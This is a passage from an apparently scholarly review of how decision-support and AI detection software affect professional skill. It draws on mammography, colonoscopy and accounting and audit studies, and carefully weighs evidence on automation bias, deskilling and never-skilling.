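Of the 76 doctors in the 1986 study who answered a survey afterwards, 94% wanted the system to be more widely available, although 30% said it took too much time when they were busy. But when seven health districts in north-west England introduced the program in 1987, only two were still using it routinely after a year. Clyma and Lancaster interviewed the people involved for *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (1993) and identified three main obstacles: too little support from consultants, negative attitudes among junior doctors and not enough clerical help.

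The program took about five minutes per patient on a desktop computer, according to Hasman, which was a serious problem. A doctor who saw 15 to 20 patients a day would have spent 75 to 100 minutes on it if all of them had abdominal pain. The program also covered only one complaint, and it became less accurate when developers tried to extend it to related conditions. Doctors had to type in findings they had already written in the patient's notes, because hospitals did not yet have electronic records that the program could use.

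Many doctors probably did not think they needed the program. Hasman describes a study of a different program, for treating fractures, in which junior doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses but right in fewer than 60% of cases. A doctor who is that sure has little reason to spend five minutes checking. Personal feedback might have corrected this overconfidence, but only in doctors who had already agreed to take part.

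The evidence about the form also weakened the case for buying computers. Liu and colleagues estimated, using necessarily rough assumptions, that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than the program. Feedback was harder to provide cheaply, because someone had to find out what happened to each patient and tell the doctor who had first seen them. Some hospitals in the 1986 study employed a part-time assistant for this kind of work, at an average cost of about £3,000 a year.

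## Computer detection of cancers in mammography and colonoscopy

Hospitals gave up the Leeds abdominal pain program partly because doctors had to type their findings into it. Software that looks for cancer in medical images needs no typing because it works directly on an X-ray or a video. It also does more of the expert's job. Doctors who used the Leeds program still examined the patient themselves, but detection software does part of the visual search that radiologists and endoscopists (doctors who inspect the inside of the body with a camera) spend years learning to do.

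Researchers have studied cancer-detection software most closely in mammography, the X-ray examination of breasts, and in colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel and removes growths that could become cancer. The mammography studies mainly measured how well doctors performed with the software and how well they caught errors. The colonoscopy studies test deskilling most directly, because researchers could count the growths that experienced doctors found with the software switched off.

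### The first prompting programs

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first detection program for mammography. The radiologist read the images as usual, then looked again at spots the program had marked before deciding whether to call the woman back for more tests. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying extra for the software a few years later. By 2008 radiologists used it on about three-quarters of the screening mammograms that Medicare covered.

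Large studies of everyday practice came only after many clinics had bought the software. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) followed 43 US facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which introduced it. At those seven, radiologists correctly cleared 90.2% of women without cancer before the change and 87.2% after, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

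Cancer is so rare in screening that most of the marks a detection program makes must be false alarms. Suppose a program puts two false marks on each woman's images, and five women in every 1,000 have cancer. For every 1,000 women screened, the radiologist has to dismiss about 2,000 false marks to find at most five women with cancer. The program will be of little help to a radiologist who learns to ignore its marks, but taking them seriously will mean calling back many healthy women.

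Fenton's radiologists were new to the software and read mostly film. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) examined more mature use of the software, across more than 625,000 digital mammograms. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 whether or not they used it. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high when they used it, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from large to almost none.

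That last comparison is suggestive because the same doctors read mammograms with and without the software. When they used it, they may have searched the unmarked parts of the image less carefully, expecting the program to catch what they missed. But the women were not randomly assigned, so the mammograms read with the software may also have been harder to read.

### Weaker and stronger readers

Computer prompts can help some doctors and harm others even when their average effect is near zero. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo et al., 2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without prompts. The original analysis had found no significant effect on average. The reanalysis estimated how well each reader could tell cancers from healthy breasts, and used the number of readers who missed each cancer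 to estimate how difficult it was to detect.

With prompts, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, most of which the program had marked. The six strongest readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones. That amounts to about 32 more correct decisions by the weaker readers and 13 fewer by the stronger ones, out of some 3,000 decisions about cancers. These changes were small and partly offset each other, which is why the average had shown no effect.

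A mark on an easy cancer helps a weaker reader who has overlooked it. A strong reader who faintly suspects a difficult cancer may dismiss the suspicion when the program leaves that spot unmarked, which would be an omission error. This explanation is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory. The finding about strong readers rests on six people and on cut-offs that the researchers chose after seeing the data, and the loss could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 26 points.

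### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether radiologists catch an AI system's errors. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

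| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the computer's suggestions were right. The very experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the others when the suggestions were wrong, but they still made mistakes on more than half of these mammograms. A clinic that tested its radiologists only with a reliable system could therefore conclude that its newest radiologist was as good as its best.

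The gap between the two columns probably overstates automation bias, because the radiologists would have got some of the mammograms in the second column wrong anyway. But those errors are unlikely to explain all of the drop of more than 50 points among the less experienced. The more important limitation is that 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, so the experiment shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence a radiologist, but not how much harm the system would do in a clinic, which depends on how often it is wrong.

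### The MASAI trial

Later systems make fewer errors. Early programs looked for features that engineers had specified, such as bright specks, whereas modern ones learn from large collections of mammograms with known outcomes. The largest randomised test of AI-supported reading so far is the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which enrolled about 106,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, brings together the trial's three sets of results.

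In standard European screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group of the MASAI trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
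| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group. That group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more, and fewer of them were invasive or large. Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds, so they include cancers that radiologists missed. They should have become more common if the AI had led radiologists to overlook dangerous tumours while finding many harmless ones.

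Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have needed treatment. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so it does not show which is true.

MASAI's result for aided performance is much stronger than anything the early software achieved. It is compatible with Dratsch's finding, because a system can mislead radiologists whenever it errs and still improve screening if it errs rarely enough. MASAI did not test how well the radiologists read without the AI after using it. They now read far fewer mammograms, which saves labour but also gives them less practice.

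### What AI adds to colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, the doctor pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back. The AI draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the lining. Adenomas are the polyps most likely to turn into cancer, and the main measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* that each additional percentage point in this rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer after the examination.

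AI raises the adenoma detection rate in most randomised trials. In a meta-analysis of 28 trials that Zhang and colleagues describe, the rate rose by a relative 20% and doctors missed 55% fewer adenomas. However, most of the extra finds were very small, and doctors also removed 39% more usually harmless growths. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

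The benefit has often been smaller outside the classic trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that her unit at Stanford tried a system for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without it, so the unit did not keep it. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial with highly experienced doctors, also found no gain. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) concluded from randomised trials that less experienced doctors tend to benefit more. But a Danish trial found a clear gain for experts and none for the others, so experience does not reliably predict who will benefit.

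### Nineteen experienced endoscopists in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish centres installed a detection system in late 2021 for a randomised trial in which it was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done on the "off" days afterwards. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

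The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Before they began using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true drop could be small or very large. Most of the endoscopists' individual detection rates fell.

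Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less focused and less motivated when they have to decide without it. They point to an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was helping them. In another experiment, with mammograms, readers detected less when they expected AI support. If such habits carry over to days without AI, doctors will still be waiting for the software to mark lesions for them.

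The result also suggests that the trials that had shown AI to be useful may have overstated its benefit. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, then in a trial where the same doctors work both with and without AI, the control group will do worse than those doctors did before they used AI, and the AI will look better than it is. Zhou objects that this idea is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's control group had been using AI.

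### Other explanations for the fall

Budzyń's team had no group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. On 1 January 2022, for example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study covered 795 examinations from before the AI arrived and 1,382 from after. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that doctors might have found less simply because they were tired or hurried. The obvious way to check would have been to compare how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, but the researchers had no record of this.

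The later patients were also younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. But age probably explains little of the drop. Even if the share of older patients had fallen by ten percentage points, the expected detection rate would have fallen by only about two. A larger share of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and the estimated effect hardly changed when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Unrecorded differences between the groups are a more serious worry, because the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

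In the same months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found before the AI was introduced. Detection would have fallen both with and without AI if patients coming in had fewer adenomas or if doctors were rushed. It would also have fallen in both groups if doctors had become less attentive and the AI only partly made up for it. This would be worse news than deskilling alone, because doctors with AI would be doing no better than they once did without it. But the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant, so there may be little to explain.

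Some of the secondary results are less worrying. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance. Advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones that are closest to becoming cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. Advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare to rule out a harmful decline, but if doctors did miss more growths, the additional ones seem to have been mostly less dangerous.

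The earlier figures may also partly reflect luck. The rate fell by 12.1 points at the centre that started highest, at 39.7%, and by much less at the two centres that started near 22%. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary period, whatever the doctors do.

Even if the AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a real skill in three months, and thought the doctors might just have changed their habits. Pilots lost their skill at navigating by beacon over years without practice, whereas these doctors still searched for polyps without help on days when the AI was off. A change in attention would be closer to complacency carried over from days with the AI, and could be reversed much faster than a lost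 skill could be relearned.

In a reply to letters about the study, the researchers called it hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is real. That seems about right, since the study is reasonable evidence that something went wrong in the four centres that winter but weak evidence about the cause.

### Three years in Yokohama

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors for much longer in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). From January 2021 to December 2023, a hospital in Yokohama had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so its doctors also alternated between working with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part.

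The team classed doctors as high detectors if their detection rate before the AI was introduced was at least 25%, and as low detectors otherwise. It then tracked their results with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when a doctor does better than a chosen standard and falls when the doctor does worse. In examinations without AI, the high detectors continued to improve and the low detectors showed no significant change.

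This is the opposite of what happened in Poland, where the centres with high rates lost the most. But Okumura's study had no comparison group without access to AI either, and over three years doctors improve with ordinary experience, better equipment and feedback. A larger improvement from those sources could hide a modest harm from AI. The matching can make the two groups of patients alike only on characteristics the hospital recorded.

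A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that in Okumura's data, doctors working without AI found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm and over, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Randomised trials generally have not found such harm, and an invasive cancer is usually hard to overlook, so differences between the patients in rooms with and without AI seem to me at least as likely an explanation as differences in what doctors noticed. If the letter is right, however, the detection rate would be misleading, because it counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with a dangerous one.

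### Before, during and after AI in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies performed by 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. Seven of the endoscopists were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers recorded the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

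| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors clearly found more while they had AI. Their rate of 36.3% afterwards mostly reflects which doctors did the examinations, although it makes it look as if they kept more than half of the gain. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. If all seven had kept their original rates, the group's rate would still have risen to about 36%. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, the group did about as well in the last phase as before it had AI. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed in any phase.

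The result for the inexperienced group therefore depends largely on four doctors. Their patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, in which doctors found polyps less often. Both changes would tend to raise the detection rate, and this comparison did not adjust for them, so it could hide a modest decline. On average, about 17 months passed between these doctors' first and last phases. If they would normally have improved in that time, an unchanged detection rate could mean that AI kept them from improving. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant relationship between time in the study and detection, and cite earlier research in which trainees stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never had AI, so they could not rule out this possibility.

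The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and may have paid little attention to the boxes. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some endoscopists disliked the system's sound signal in particular. A doctor who mostly ignores a tool has little chance to become dependent on it, so we may learn more from this group about doctors who are indifferent to AI than about those who rely on it.

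### How far the three studies conflict

The studies differ in nearly everything that might matter.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided testing | Within about three months, with AI on other days | Over three years, with AI in other rooms | After AI was removed |
| Growths counted | Adenomas of any size | Adenomas of any size | Polyps of 5 mm or more |
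| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | No significant change |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Running totals instead | Experienced 0.93 (0.76–1.12), inexperienced 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a lower one means doctors became less likely to find anything. The Polish interval and the Norwegian one for experienced doctors overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. A true odds ratio of 0.8 would fit both, and would mean that a doctor who used to find something in 28% of patients now does so in about 24%. The Norwegian study therefore does not refute the Polish one, and "no significant change" is compatible with a loss that would matter to patients. For inexperienced doctors, the interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about seven.

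Timing could also reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be temporary and disappear once doctors no longer have AI to rely on. That would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. But if a clinic kept its AI, its doctors could still do worse whenever the system was off, as the Polish doctors did. The Japanese doctors also worked with and without AI, however, and their performance did not decline.

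The choice of what to count may matter just as much. AI mainly helps doctors find very small growths. If doctors who have AI stop looking hard for those, their adenoma detection rate will fall, but their detection rate for polyps of 5 mm or more and the number of advanced adenomas they find will stay the same. The Polish and Norwegian figures, taken together, fit this pattern, although nobody has tested the explanation.

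Together the studies make a large, lasting and universal loss of skill unlikely, but a temporary drop of a few points remains quite possible among experienced doctors who work both with and without AI. None gives good evidence that AI improves doctors' own skills. The Japanese high detectors improved but might have done so anyway, and the inexperienced Norwegians did not keep their gain. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo helped to write both the Polish and the Norwegian papers, so their disagreement is not between rival research groups. He has received fees from Olympus, which makes the system the Polish centres used, but that would give him a reason to play down deskilling rather than report it.

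Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work with and without AI in random order. Including clinics that never receive the AI during the trial and recording inspection times would help researchers separate the effect of AI from that of a heavier winter workload.

### Doctors who train with AI

Experienced endoscopists learned to find polyps before AI could do it for them, but trainees who start with AI might never learn properly, a problem called never-skilling. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked for never-skilling in Poland and found the reverse. Three doctors had trained with AI and three without, each performing at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor performed afterwards without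 AI.

Doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for those who had not. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flat and easy to miss. They seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, though the time was missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues think the doctors learned to look more thoroughly because of frequent alerts during training.

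With 6,000 patients, the difference is highly statistically significant, but the study compared only six doctors and did not assign their training at random. There are 20 ways to pick three doctors out of six, so even if AI training had no effect, the three best would all end up in the AI group one time in 20. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a gap of five points between two groups of three could easily reflect who happened to be in them. The study is little more than a reason to doubt that training with AI must produce poor endoscopists.

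The study also followed the trainees only into work without AI, where it found no sign of dependence. It did not test whether they would notice the AI's mistakes. Dratsch's least experienced radiologists did as well as the experts when the AI's suggestions were right, but worse than them when the suggestions were wrong. A trainee who has rarely seen the system miss a polyp may have the same weakness.

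### Rules for training and practice

Professional societies have begun to write rules without waiting for this evidence. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), a position statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, requires doctors who use AI to be competent in standard endoscopy first and to understand the basics of how AI works. They should also learn about automation bias and the opposite tendency to dismiss a system after seeing it err, and should not base decisions on AI alone. Clinics should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after introducing a system.

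These are expert opinions, because the panel found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence formally. It made no recommendation on whether trainees should have AI from the start or only after learning the basics. According to Zhou, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on using AI detection at all, because it was so uncertain whether AI reduces bowel cancer and deaths.

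Others have proposed more specific rules. *Training future endoscopists*, a survey of American trainees, proposes that trainees start without AI and gradually use it more once they can find polyps by themselves to a set standard. This would protect against never-skilling, but if Orzeszko's result holds up, it would also delay trainees' use of a tool that helps them learn. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend regular work or simulator sessions with the AI switched off. They think doctors may be shifting their attention from spotting polyps to exposing the whole lining and deciding what to remove, which is harmless as long as they can still spot polyps when the AI fails or misleads them.

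These proposals resemble the hand-flying that regulators recommend to airlines, but nobody has shown that they work for endoscopists. Mori told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now". The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they worked without AI on many days, so unaided practice may not be enough if doctors are only half attentive.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want clinics to record performance with and without AI separately. Otherwise a clinic that leaves its AI on could meet the European rule on monitoring and never notice that its doctors had become worse at working without it. Separate records would work better for a whole clinic than for one doctor. A clinic would need roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and 800 from afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. A group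 of doctors could reach that number in a few months, but a single endoscopist who switched the AI off one day a week might need years.

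## Accounting and audit software

An accounting firm in Northern Europe used a program for seven years without ever switching it off to see how its staff would manage. The firm learned how much they depended on the program only after giving it up. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the case from 25 interviews with 16 people, most of whom worked at the firm.

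The firm had nearly 1,000 employees, some of whom kept other companies' books. Part of their work was fixed-asset accounting, which records how buildings, machines and other lasting property lose value. This is difficult in the firm's country because the tax rules and the accounting rules differ. In an invented example, a client buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. Its total tax deductions exceed its accounting write-offs by €15,000 after one year and €23,750 after two. An accountant has to track this difference for every asset, and a mistake is hard to trace after a few years.

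### Seven years with the program

Until 2008 the accountants did much of this by hand. They often made errors and routinely had to answer the tax office's questions. The firm then bought a specialised program. The accountants entered each asset's price and chose a depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. The vendor updated the program whenever the law changed. Errors became rare, the tax office had few questions, and the accountants had more time for other work.

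The accountants also had ways to keep learning. Pressing F1 showed the steps behind a calculation, and the vendor ran training courses. The firm appointed one accountant as "key user" to attend the courses and teach the others. But the others rarely pressed F1. Amy (all the names are pseudonyms) recalled tuning out during internal training. When the tax office did ask a question, Mary copied the program's suggested answer into her reply. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports, but they stopped checking them.

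In 2015 senior managers moved the firm onto a single standard system, which had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do that work in Excel. The key user left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, because the old program had always done it. Amy said the accountants hadn't really known that the program did this, or that it needed to be done. When the head of the unit asked where certain numbers in a tax report came from, an accountant could say only that they came from the program's report.

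The firm had to call in the vendor's consultants to correct the reports. Its accountants then worked out the program's methods from old client files, studied tax law, wrote their own manuals and attended courses, which were now compulsory. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

### Why nobody noticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with four loops.

| Loop | How it works |
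|---|---|
| Practice | The task is hard, so the accountant works attentively, becomes more skilled and slowly finds it easier |
| Reliance | The task is hard, so the accountant hands it to the program and finds it easier at once |
| Individual erosion | The accountant relies on the program, sees no problems, pays less attention and loses skill, which makes the task harder without the program |
| Organisational erosion | Reliance improves the firm's results, so managers see no need to enforce training, and the accountants pay less attention and lose skill |

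While the program ran, managers saw no problems. Before 2008, a question from the tax office might have shown an accountant that she had misunderstood a rule. Once the program wrote the reports, she could misunderstand a rule without prompting any questions, because the program's reports were correct. The accountants also felt that they could still find the knowledge in the software and its manual if they needed it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that the explanations may even have encouraged reliance, because staff knew they could look things up.

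The firm was at least as much to blame as its accountants. It left the expertise with one person, made outside training voluntary for everyone else and never tested what they knew. Busy accountants had little reason to study rules the program already applied. The managers who dropped the program did not fully understand how much it did, and by then many of the accountants could not have explained it to them.

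Bainbridge expected operators of automated plants to lose their skills in much the same way, but the accountants had months to relearn the work and could pay consultants in the meantime.

### What a single case can show

The case shows that professionals can lose the ability to do a task, or even to explain it, without anyone noticing for years, but not how often this happens. The researchers found the problem by chance during a broader study of automation, because the accountants were already struggling. They would probably have found nothing to report at a firm that had given up similar software without trouble.

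The size of the loss is uncertain too. Only four of the people interviewed had lost skill, and they were speaking from memory. Nobody had tested them before 2008 or after 2015. The job was also harder when they returned to it. Before 2008 they had a customised module for fixed assets. In 2015 they had a spreadsheet, no key user and seven years of changes in tax law to catch up on, so they would have struggled somewhat even if they had forgotten nothing. Amy and Mary had joined at around the time the program arrived and never learned the finer points, so their difficulties were not all due to lost skill.

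The loops fit the interviews, but the researchers also built them from the interviews, so the case cannot test them.

The case does not show that buying the program was a mistake. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the firm's accounting manager still thought it highly beneficial and believed that complacency had left his team unprepared. Seven years of faster work with fewer errors may well have been worth the difficult period afterwards. But the accountants could not have caught a serious error if the program had made one, and the firm had become dependent on a single vendor.

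### The theory of technology dominance

The accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton predicted this kind of loss in 1998. They wanted to explain why large accounting firms had almost entirely abandoned the expert systems they had once expected to save labour and spread expertise. Their theory of technology dominance concerns what happens when a program, rather than its user, comes to control a decision. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the theory's eight propositions and reviews the tests of them.

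Four propositions describe when people rely on a program. Novices rely on it because they have little else to guide them. More experienced people rely on it mainly when the task is complex, they know the program well, and its approach is similar to their own.

The theory predicts that when the program is more expert than its user, less skilled users run a greater risk of deciding badly. A novice may misread the evidence, enter the wrong facts, and then be unable to tell that the advice makes no sense. It also predicts that experts will decide better with the program, by treating it as an "electronic colleague" and weighing its advice against their own view.

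The last two propositions are that, in the long run, people who keep using such a program lose skill or never acquire it, and that a profession relying on such programs stops developing new knowledge.

### Novices and experts with the software

The evidence on reliance mostly supports the theory. Hampton (2005) set out to test all four propositions in one experiment and found strong support for three. He could not test the fourth, familiarity, because every participant claimed to know the program well. Jensen and colleagues (2010) found that novices relied much more than experts on a program for judging whether people were telling the truth.

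Williams analysed field data on more than 4,900 transactions at an organisation that used a decision aid, and found that people relied less on more complex aids. If complex aids usually go with complex tasks, as Sutton and colleagues suggest, the theory predicts the opposite.

Several experiments support the prediction that novices are at greater risk. *Impact of intelligent decision aids on expert and novice decision‐makers' judgments* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2004) found that a program for insolvency decisions increased bias among novices and reduced it among experts. In studies of tax software, certain prompts led inexperienced users into costly decisions, while experienced users took the prompts into account without overreacting. Seow (2011) asked novices to find weaknesses in a company's internal controls. Those whose program led them through a fixed list missed more of the weaknesses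 not on it.

Some results from medicine do not fit this pattern. Inexperienced endoscopists in Norway found more polyps while they had AI, and the strongest readers of mammograms may have done worse with computer prompts. This may be because detection software examines the image itself, whereas an accounting program often depends on facts that the user has to interpret first, so a novice's misunderstanding can do more damage in accounting.

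Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that recent results are "more questionable" on whether experts benefit. They blame programs that do not let the expert take an active part in the decision. They may be right, and the original theory did assume that the expert would take an active part. But the prediction that experts benefit becomes hard to refute if researchers judge a program badly designed only after it has failed to help, so they would need to classify the design before they see the results.

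### Auditors without their software

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are reliable, and large audit firms give them software that sets out how to do it. Dowling and Leech (2007), in *Audit support systems and decision aids*, studied the systems at five international firms and defined a system's restrictiveness, broadly, as how far it limits an auditor's choices. Firms have good reasons to prefer restrictive systems, which make audits more consistent, enforce the firm's methods and produce the records regulators want to see.

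Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, tested what long-term users knew without the software. Auditors from three international firms had to list the main business risks facing clients in an industry they knew. Those whose usual software gave them little help with decisions listed more relevant risks. The auditors had about six years of experience on average, according to Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*

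Dowling and colleagues called their study exploratory. It covered only three firms, so the difference could also come from whom each firm hired, how it trained them or which clients it served. Listing risks mainly tests knowledge, and an auditor who lists fewer may still recognise a serious one when looking at a real client.

In 2012 Stuart and Prawitt compared auditors from two firms, one of which had much more formal procedures. The groups did equally well on two simple tasks, but auditors from the more formal firm did significantly worse on two complex ones. The equal performance on simple tasks makes it less likely that the more formal firm just had worse auditors, though simple tasks may not reveal a difference in ability. The pattern is consistent with erosion of judgement, since a fixed procedure gives people plenty of practice at routine steps and less at deciding what to do when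 the steps don't fit.

McCall, Arnold and Sutton (2008) came closer to showing cause and effect. In their experiment, some participants learned an accounting task with a computer system that made information easy to find, while others searched through printed material. The computer group did better while it had the system. Several weeks later, when neither group could look anything up, the computer group remembered less and performed worse. Because the participants were still learning, the result is evidence of never-skilling over a few weeks rather than deskilling over a career.

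The evidence for deskilling among experienced accountants is therefore weaker than the theory's supporters sometimes imply. It comes mainly from the accounting firm, a few comparisons between audit firms, and interviews such as those in Axelsen's *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge* (2012). Researchers have hardly tested the prediction that whole professions will stagnate, because nobody has a good measure of how fast a profession's knowledge should grow.

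### Software designed to teach

Arnold and colleagues also tried to design a program that would teach people while they worked. Over three days, 67 novice accountants worked through six re-enacted client cases, each using one of four versions of the program. Some versions arranged information on the screen the way experts mentally organise it, and some displayed explanations automatically rather than only on request. Both changes brought the novices' understanding of how the facts fitted together closer to that of experts.

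Automatic explanations might have helped at the accounting firm, where staff had explanations one key away and hardly used them. But all four groups in the experiment had a program, so the results show only that some designs teach more than others. Earlier attempts to teach through explanations had at best modest success, according to Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018), in *How Much Automation Is Too Much?*

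That paper also describes a large audit firm where new auditors felt that its restrictive software had made them more knowledgeable, while experienced colleagues complained that it kept them from focusing on the riskiest areas. A firm that relies on junior staff to report a loss of skill may therefore not find out about it.

### Audits with AI

Recent studies have not yet established whether AI has the same effect. For *AI Use in Auditing* (2025), Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, mostly partners and managers at large audit firms. The interviewees said their firms limited deskilling by restricting AI to narrow tasks, training junior auditors and leaving its use optional. But managers who chose not to use an AI tool had to explain why, which may make it less optional in practice. The interviews show that firms know about the risk, which the accounting firm's managers recognised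 too late, but not whether the precautions work.

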